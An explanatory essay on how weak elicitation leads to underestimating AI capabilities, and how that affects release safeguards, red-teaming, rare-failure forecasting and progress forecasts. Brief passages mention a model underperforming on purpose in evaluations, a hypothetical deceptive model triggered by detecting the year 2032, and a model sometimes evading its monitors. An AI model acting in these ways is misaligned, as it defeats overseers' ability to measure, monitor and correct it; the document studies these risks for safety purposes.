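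Real results are usually less extreme than the table because errors are not independent. The First Exam found them concentrated in particular families of questions. A model that lacks necessary knowledge may fail all 20 attempts, while one that has it may complete all 20 steps. Also, if a program can catch and repeat each failed step, even a fairly unreliable model can finish a long job, as MAKER did with the Tower of Hanoi.

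Whether a user needs one success or reliable performance does not depend only on whether the use is harmful. A mathematician looking for a counterexample needs only one success, if it is easy to check. An attacker may need reliability, for example when a single mistake would alert the people defending a network. Evaluators therefore have to work out how many attempts a user would get, whether the user could recognise a success, and what the consequences of a failure would be.

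Contamination and cheating can distort both average scores and single successes, but they are especially misleading when a tester relies on one success. One memorised answer barely changes an average over 500 tasks, but if a tester takes it as proof that a model can solve a new problem, the conclusion is unfounded.

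## How an underestimate affects decisions to release a model

Before an AI company releases a model, it decides which safeguards to add, such as filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and security against theft of the weights. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users, so companies usually reserve the strongest ones for models they believe are dangerous. A company that underestimates what a model can do may release it without safeguards it would otherwise have added.

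### From a threshold to a release

The process starts with a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Another is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

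The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it also sets lower "alert thresholds" so that it knows when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

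These rules take effect only if someone detects the ability. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of the development of a model called Astra in August 2026, after internal tests found that the model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If weaker tests had missed this, the same rules would have let the work continue.

Most underestimates arise at the next step, the evaluation. OpenAI has committed to testing models with the best scaffolds available, using a version that rarely refuses, and to fine-tuning a model if it plans to release the weights. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. All three companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025), which commits them to state-of-the-art elicitation. They must try at least as hard to draw out a model's capabilities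 as the people likely to misuse it, and test it with tools and scaffolds like those its users will have.

Companies have sometimes done much less than they could to draw out a model's abilities in tests. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. On some of METR's RE-Bench tasks, Anthropic later scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51, which exceeded Anthropic's score for the same model by ten times as much as Sonnet 3.7 did. Google DeepMind raised its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing for several attempts instead of one.

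An outside evaluator can ask a developer how it got its results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR did this before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. METR also had an AI system read the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

A safety margin allows for what the tests miss. Signatories of the European code must take account of weak elicitation and later improvements when they set their margins. Suppose a score of 60 is dangerous, and a company keeps a 10-point margin by adding safeguards at 50. The company releases a model that scores 45 without those safeguards. If better elicitation would have raised the score by 20 points, the model is really at 65, above the dangerous level, and the margin covered only half of the elicitation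 gap.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured its safety margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic tested models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and wanted the tests to flag a model that would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. In the worst case, fourfold growth between tests would leave a factor of only 1.5 for everything else. Davidson and colleagues estimated that tools or worked examples alone could improve results on some tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict a margin with its methods.

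A model that seems to fall just short of a threshold may get none of the stricter safeguards. Good filters take months to build and test, so a company that discovers after release that it underestimated the model can't add them right away.

### A worked example

The quality of a test can determine whether safeguards are worth their cost. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that safe models always get a clean result. If p is this prior chance and d is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is

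p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. A test that catches 90% of them would miss 20, so 20 of the 820 clean results (2.4%) would be wrong. If it caught half of them, it would miss 100, and 100 of the 900 clean results (about 11%) would be wrong.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 100 units of harm, and that safeguards prevent all of it but have drawbacks equivalent to 5 units of harm.

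| After a clean result | Test catches 90% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Expected harm without safeguards | 2.4 | 11.1 |
| Cost of safeguards | 5 | 5 |
| Cheaper choice | Leave them out | Add them |

The two choices have the same expected loss when the test catches about 79% of dangerous models. The company does worst when it has the weaker test but believes it has the stronger one, because it then saves 5 units on safeguards while the expected harm is 11.

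With either test, leaving out the safeguards would have the lower expected loss if the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 5%, but adding them would if it is 50%. This prior rises as models improve, so a test that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. At a prior of 50%, a clean result justifies leaving out the safeguards only if the test catches at least about 95% of dangerous models.

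Real safeguards don't prevent all harm, which weakens the case for adding them. If they prevented only 40% of the harm in the right-hand column, they would reduce it by 4.4 units, which would not be enough to justify adding them.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced a decision like this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one trial, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model's help as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It therefore applied stricter protections as a precaution, including classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the stricter protections.

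Weak elicitation does less damage if a company adds safeguards by default and omits them only when it can rule out danger. A weak test can't rule out danger, so the company still adds them. If it instead required proof of danger before adding safeguards, every ability it failed to find would make release look safer. But adding safeguards by default helps only if the company recognises that its test was weak. A company that mistakenly thinks its test catches 90% of dangerous models will also think it has ruled out the danger.

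Safeguards can be missing even after a sound release decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025 but did not turn them on for these exchanges until April 2026.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter later or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and train the model further. In the worked example, suppose the company could notice trouble and step in soon enough to prevent 80% of the harm. The expected harm with the weaker test would then fall from 11.1 to 2.2, and releasing without safeguards would be the better choice. If the company had published the weights, the expected harm would stay at 11.1.

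Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on puzzles like those in InterCode-CTF.

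The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below the High level in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it was not a substantial advance over them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The study imitated what a capable attacker would do with the weights, so it gives much better evidence than a test of the original model. But the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's estimate of o3. If weak elicitation had led OpenAI to underestimate o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss too.

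The study also could not include methods that nobody had invented yet. AISLE's scanning program, which got gpt-oss-120b to find the FreeBSD flaw, came months later. That result shows that people keep building better tools for a model after its developer can no longer withdraw it, though not that the model is above OpenAI's threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. People still dispute how large an advance Mythos was, especially at finding flaws. But if Anthropic had tested the model with a small token budget and concluded that it was a routine improvement, it might have released it to everyone, giving attackers access at the same time as defenders.

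A restricted release also makes an underestimate easier to correct, because if users discover an ability that the company's testers missed, the company knows who those users are. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Delaying Mythos was expensive for Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to critics in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, lists the delay and strict biological safeguards among its commercially costly decisions. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of those decisions. Restricting Mythos also had a security drawback, because organisations outside the program could not use it to check their own software.

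### When a model is safe because it is weak

A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, because it is unlikely to use that ability, or because safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines these arguments in eight claims about the risk of its models acting harmfully on their own. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful work without anyone noticing. One limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

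In October 2026, METR published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

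The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

A safety argument that depends mainly on a model being too weak to cause a catastrophe can fail suddenly if the capability estimate is wrong. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing it, to try, and to get past the safeguards. The table uses made-up numbers to compare two arguments that give the same overall risk.

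| | Mostly weakness | Three kinds of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable | 0.4% | 10% |
| Chance that it tries, if capable | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail, if it tries | 50% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Overall risk if the model is in fact capable | 25% | 1% |

Real cases could be worse than either column, because a more capable model may also be better at avoiding monitors.

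Anthropic's policy allows for arguments that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited. Anthropic expects that the first safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a model is safe enough, may "rely heavily on capability limitations", with more evidence about safeguards and the models' behaviour as danger becomes harder to rule out. It is difficult to know when to make that change. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that models' time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the abilities were getting harder to measure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. At the reported rate, the time horizon would roughly triple in six months, so an argument based on limited capabilities could stop being valid before the next report.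 Anthropic has also committed to publishing a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, but that too depends on Anthropic noticing the difference in capability.

Estimates of whether AI can automate AI research can rest on thin evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this ability, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like. It based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

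METR had much better access when it later reviewed the models that Anthropic had in July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can therefore be right that a model is safe for now but late to notice that it needs stronger protections.

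### Capability overhang

The decisions described so far concern one model at a time, but if many released models have abilities that nobody has found, a single discovery can make all of them more dangerous on the same day. This risk is why capability overhang is a safety concern.

The argument is that companies are competing to build the next model, so they have little time to learn everything the current one can do. Researchers then keep finding better prompts and scaffolds for years, as they did with GPT-3. A threshold is supposed to give warning before a model becomes dangerous, but if tests underestimate what the model can do, the warning comes after the model has passed the threshold. To avoid this, evaluators would have to anticipate the methods researchers will use over the next several years.

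Sceptics think the overhang in current models is smaller than this suggests. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably brings out much of the easily accessible ability on those tasks. Many remaining failures also look like poor reasoning, which no scaffold would fix. A method that costs more than hiring a person matters less in practice, though a wealthy attacker might still pay for it.

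The overhang is probably larger on messy work that no program can grade, because companies have trained models less on it. An evaluator could allow for this by assuming a model would do messy work as well as it does comparable work that a program can grade. That would usually be a cautious estimate, but it would be little help in estimating an ability unlike anything in the tests.

The overhang can also shrink in one area while it grows in another. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to find out how well its models write software, and much less reason to find out how well they can identify an anonymous writer.

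### Whether to search harder and publish the results

Evaluators who look for hidden abilities may reduce the overhang, but they may also help other people use what they find. Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, defended looking for these abilities in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued for sharing tests, results, and descriptions of what models do well and badly. He also argued for sharing small improvements in agent design when they are hard to separate from the results.

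Christiano argued that agents built from language models were weak in 2023 because people had invested very little in them. As the incentives grew, investment would rise quickly and people would make all the easy improvements at once. More early work on agents would use up some of this unused potential, which Christiano compared to dry tinder, so later progress would be slower and less surprising. Christiano also thought that agents whose steps people could read were a fairly safe way to build powerful systems, but was ambivalent about making agents better as a goal in itself, because this could also draw in investment and leave less time to prepare.

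Critics answer that elicitation research is capabilities research, so a thorough public search for what models can do would cause some of the danger it is meant to measure. A scaffold that helps an evaluator measure hacking ability also helps an attacker hack, and a method that works on an old model will often work on a new one. Publishing impressive results can also persuade companies to spend more on AI.

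The disagreement depends partly on whether early work replaces later work or adds to it. Suppose agents would reach a certain level in 2030 without publication. If publication only moves some of the progress forward to 2027, people get more warning and a smaller jump later. If it also attracts money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, agents may reach the 2030 level in 2028, leaving everyone two fewer years to prepare. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger.

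Evaluators can search for the prompts and scaffolds that bring out a model's full abilities without publishing everything they find. They might publish a score but keep the prompt or scaffold private, or tell the developer and wait to publish until it has added safeguards. Telling the developer first works less well with open weights, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already have. Withholding the method makes the score hard to check, and readers cannot tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the evaluators did not search well enough.

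Disputes about secrecy have already affected METR's reviews. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

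In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. Cotra thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. If that is right, redaction does harm beyond any one review, because other researchers cannot find mistakes in the evidence or learn from it. But Anthropic's reason for redacting is a safety concern as well as a commercial one if faster progress by its rivals would leave less time to prepare.

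### The cost of excessive caution

A company could avoid most of these problems by treating every model as dangerous, but that would sometimes be a mistake. The table shows when, using the numbers from the worked example to give the total cost over 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous.

| Policy | Cost of safeguards | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards to every model | 500 | 0 | 500 |
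| Add them only when a test that catches 90% finds danger | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| Add them only when a test that catches 50% finds danger | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

Treating every model as dangerous costs 210 units more than relying on the good test, but 550 less than relying on the poor one. Better elicitation can therefore save money as well as prevent harm, because it can give a company good reason to leave out safeguards. In this example, replacing the poor test with the good one would be worth up to 2.1 units per model, even to a company that already adds safeguards to every model.

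*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports some of the drawbacks of an early version of Anthropic's filters. The filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. In 100 million ordinary exchanges, that would mean 380,000 additional refusals. These refusals probably affect biologists and security researchers most, because their legitimate questions look most like dangerous ones. Some of them may switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

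Competition can also make caution less effective. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but does not commit to following them alone. Overestimating a model is now less disruptive because a false alarm no longer obliges Anthropic to stop work, but a correct finding of danger no longer obliges it to stop either.

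## How an underestimate leaves gaps in red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a model by looking for harmful abilities and behaviour. A red team has limited time, so it lists what might go wrong and concentrates on the dangers that seem likely and serious. If the team believes a model can't do something, it has little reason to check whether the model would do it for a criminal.

Suppose a team can test only 10 of 30 areas, and ranks them by the chance that the model has a dangerous ability multiplied by the harm that ability could do. An area with a 20% chance and 100 units of harm scores 20. If the team wrongly puts the chance at 1%, the area scores 1 and probably misses the top 10. The team collects no evidence about it, so nothing corrects the mistake. An overestimate is easier to correct, because it leads the team to test the area and find little there.

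Past failures also influence what testers look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests based on difficult real conversations that earlier models had not handled well. OpenAI has also dropped some older tests because recent models score close to the maximum. Building tests from past failures is a sensible way to track known problems, but those failures can't include misuse of an ability that no earlier model had. OpenAI later added a warning to its results on the model's aims and conduct, saying that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

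An underestimate can leave some areas untested and others badly tested. Testers may also run too few tests to see a rare behaviour.

### Areas that nobody tests

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that nobody knows everything a language model can do. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model will improve overall, but not which tasks it will learn. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Users can also type anything they like, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone asks for it.

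To illustrate this, the researchers had language models predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, a task people did not normally use them for. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program designed to make such predictions. When the prompt included race, the model was 2.21 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

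An accuracy of 63% is poor, and Ganguli and colleagues call both systems unreliable. The experiment therefore shows that an ability can go unnoticed, but not that this happened to a strong ability. GPT-4's skill at inferring personal details from Reddit comments is more worrying, because Staab and colleagues knew of no one who had measured it by the time OpenAI released the model.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe an "unexpected capabilities problem". They argue that testing a model on every possible task is nearly impossible, and that its abilities can grow after release as people fine-tune it, connect it to tools and find better prompts. Unexpected abilities also make safeguards harder to design, because a filter that blocks questions about weapons does nothing about a dangerous ability its designers never considered.

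Testers don't have to try every task, though, because many abilities improve together. If a model gets much better at programming, a sensible team will suspect it has also got better at hacking. Some sudden jumps in measured ability may also come from the test, since Hu and Frank found signs of ability in small models when they used less demanding methods. The argument therefore applies best to abilities that are unlike anything in existing tests or that depend on tools nobody has built yet.

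### Hacking tests that models have outgrown

Hacking has been on every major developer's testing list for years, but in 2026 testers began to run out of tasks that were hard enough. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score shows only that it is at least that good.

AISI ran into this problem in May. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in AISI's narrow hacking suite would take an expert 12 hours, and that only six would take eight hours or more. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so it can compare them over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons.

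Public tests have become outdated even faster. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin says its AI agents, with extra training and help from human experts, surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater calls these benchmarks "useless" and thinks testers are still far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells red-teaming, so it benefits if customers distrust public tests, but AISI's experience supports his complaint.

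AISI responded by building harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a company network with stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", so even specialists who were tracking rapid progress had underestimated how soon a model would succeed.

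Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But AISI had turned off the model's hacking safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

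Zero Energy does have one advantage over a hacking puzzle, which is that an open-ended test can reveal methods nobody anticipated. The designer of a puzzle usually has a solution in mind, so the puzzle mostly tests for methods the designer already knows. The models attacked Zero Energy by routes that AISI had not planned.

A team's beliefs can also go out of date within days. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that expert assessments and a few days of internal tests led it to conclude that it could no longer rule out critical hacking ability in Astra.

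### Areas that people test badly

A team may plan to test an area but use weak prompts, which can lower a model's performance, or testers who don't know the subject. These testers may not know what to ask for, and may not recognise a dangerous answer. If a tester has a 50% chance of drawing out an ability and a 50% chance of recognising it once it appears, they will detect it only 25% of the time. A specialist with a 90% chance of each would detect it 81% of the time.

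Anthropic's and OpenAI's hacking models may still need considerable human expertise to work well, according to people who used them on real systems (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). A generalist who spends an afternoon with such a model and finds nothing has learned little about what a specialist could do with it. Non-experts are still the right people to test what a novice could do.

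Underestimating a model makes bad testing more likely, because a manager who thinks the model is weak at biology has little reason to hire a biologist. The team's report will still list biology as tested, which can be more misleading than leaving it out, since a reader might ask about a missing subject.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Even expert testers can miss a behaviour if it happens only once in many thousands of queries. If a model fails with probability p on each query, the chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

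(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The table shows how many failures ten million similar queries could produce if the true rate were at this upper bound.

| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
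| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true number could be much lower, or even zero. But tests often find no failures even when the model sometimes fails. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a team that runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, while ten million queries would produce about 100 failures. To lower the upper bound to one failure, the team would have to run three times as many tests as the number of queries it is worried about.

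The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what users will ask. If a team writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times, it has 10,000 tests. But if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the question and not the wording, those tests provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones would, and the upper bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

Conditions can also change after the test. Hilton (2025) warns in *Low probability estimation* that failures too rare to find by random sampling can become much more likely in new circumstances. For example, a hypothetical deceptive model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests in 2026 would not reveal the deception, however many the team ran.

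### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test usually records only whether a model failed, so a query that fails once in 1,000 attempts looks the same as one that never fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference between such queries to predict failures that have not happened yet. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour to look for, and collect queries like those that users will send.
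2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. Testers can sample many answers and count, or calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
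5. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S = 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A straight line here means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability p of at least 0.01% of eliciting the behaviour, and that for one in 1,000, p is at least 0.1%. With that tenfold increase in queries, −ln p is multiplied by 0.75, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the next two tenfold increases have the same effect, −ln p falls to 3.89, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

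Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-50,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models in their main test, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error across that test was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

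The method underestimated the risk in 34% of these forecasts. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of just the ten highest, underestimated it in 72%.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but excludes other answers with the same meaning. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

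The forecasts assume that future queries will be of the same kind as the test queries, and that users won't change their approach in response to the model's answers, though a determined attacker would. The researchers forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries. Because testers have to choose a behaviour first, the method can't find a danger nobody has thought of.

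Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried two other approaches on small models. One searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, and the other extrapolates from the model's scores for possible next tokens. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and searching for inputs did best.

### Finding what the tests missed

Developers can release a model in stages and learn from its first users. Anderljung and colleagues consider this one of the main ways people have discovered the limits of models' abilities. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers, then to more people working on defence. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a program that gives vetted security professionals its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models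 to More Security Teams* (2026).

Staged access brings in people with more varied skills than a red team has, while the developer can still change the safeguards. But the first users mostly do the work they were given access for. Security professionals may learn a lot about the model's hacking ability but little about whether it can identify an anonymous writer. The first users may also be too few to see rare behaviour. If 1,000 people send 100 queries each without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still one in 33,000, or about 300 failures in ten million queries.

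Outside experts are most useful where the developer's own tests are weak, because they can write better prompts and judge the answers properly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint assessment by British and American government testers, which included turning known software flaws into working attacks. Experts can also suggest dangers that the developer overlooked, but a team hired to study hacking is unlikely to discover an unexpected ability in chemistry. Some tests are also risky to run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after an incident it reported in August 2026. It announced on 1 October that it could resume most testing with tighter controls on internet access, according to the same paper.

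Monitoring real use is the best way to find rare behaviour, because it can cover every query. OpenAI monitors all the work Astra does with tools for outside users, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its users' interests. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers also track the highest elicitation probability among real queries, which could warn them before the first failure.

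A monitor can produce many false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose that ten million queries include 3,000 failures, and that a monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless queries. It would catch 2,850 failures, miss 150, and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 22% of its alerts would be real. A monitor also can't cover copies of a model that people run on their own computers, and it may miss harms its designers didn't expect. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed the model to do so.

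Companies can also pay people to report problems. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional security report (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who get past the safeguards of leading models. These rewards can attract specialists a company wouldn't have thought to hire.

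But people look for whatever earns a reward. Someone who finds that a model is unexpectedly good at identifying anonymous writers has not found a security flaw, and may have nowhere to report the discovery. An attacker may also earn more by keeping a discovery secret. Unless a scheme records failed attempts, nobody knows how many people tried, so a lack of reports can't put an upper bound on the failure rate. A developer could cover more of the gaps by also paying for repeatable demonstrations of any dangerous ability that its own tests missed.

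## How underestimates enter forecasts of AI progress

Governments and companies have to plan for models that do not exist yet. They usually rely on forecasts that extend a trend from current test scores. Those forecasts can be too low because the tests understate what today's models can do or because progress is faster than the forecasters expect.

### Two ways to be late

A simple forecast assumes that some measure of ability doubles at regular intervals:

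H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the measure today, t is the number of months from now, and d is the doubling time in months. Forecasters often use the time horizon as the measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 5 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months. Reaching 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, would take five doublings, or 18 months. A forecaster who thinks the current horizon is only 2.5 hours expects six doublings, so the forecast is 3.6 months too late. A forecaster who has the right starting point but assumes a doubling time of 7 months predicts 35 months, which is 17 months too late.

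A forecast that starts from half the true time horizon predicts every milestone one doubling time late, however distant the milestone. An error in the growth rate gets worse over time. Time horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year with a 7-month doubling time and about 10-fold with a 3.6-month one. If the faster rate is correct, a forecast using the slower one is too low by a factor of about three after one year and nine after two.

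Weak elicitation can cause both errors. When AISI raised its token limit on hacking tasks, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. That is 2.6 doublings, so if such horizons double every four months, a forecast starting from the lower figure would be about ten months late.

If a test understated every model's abilities by the same factor, it would still give the right growth rate. But AISI found that newer models made better use of extra tokens. Suppose an old model can do 10-minute tasks with either a low or a high token limit, while a model released a year later can do 40-minute tasks with the low limit and four-hour tasks with the high one. A tester using the low limit would calculate a doubling time of 6 months, while the high limit gives 2.6 months.

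### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon by how long a human expert would take, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours. METR estimates how long each task takes people, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rates. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

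Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, H is its 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is H · 0.25^(1/β). With an illustrative β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes half of ten-hour tasks would complete about 80% of one-hour tasks.

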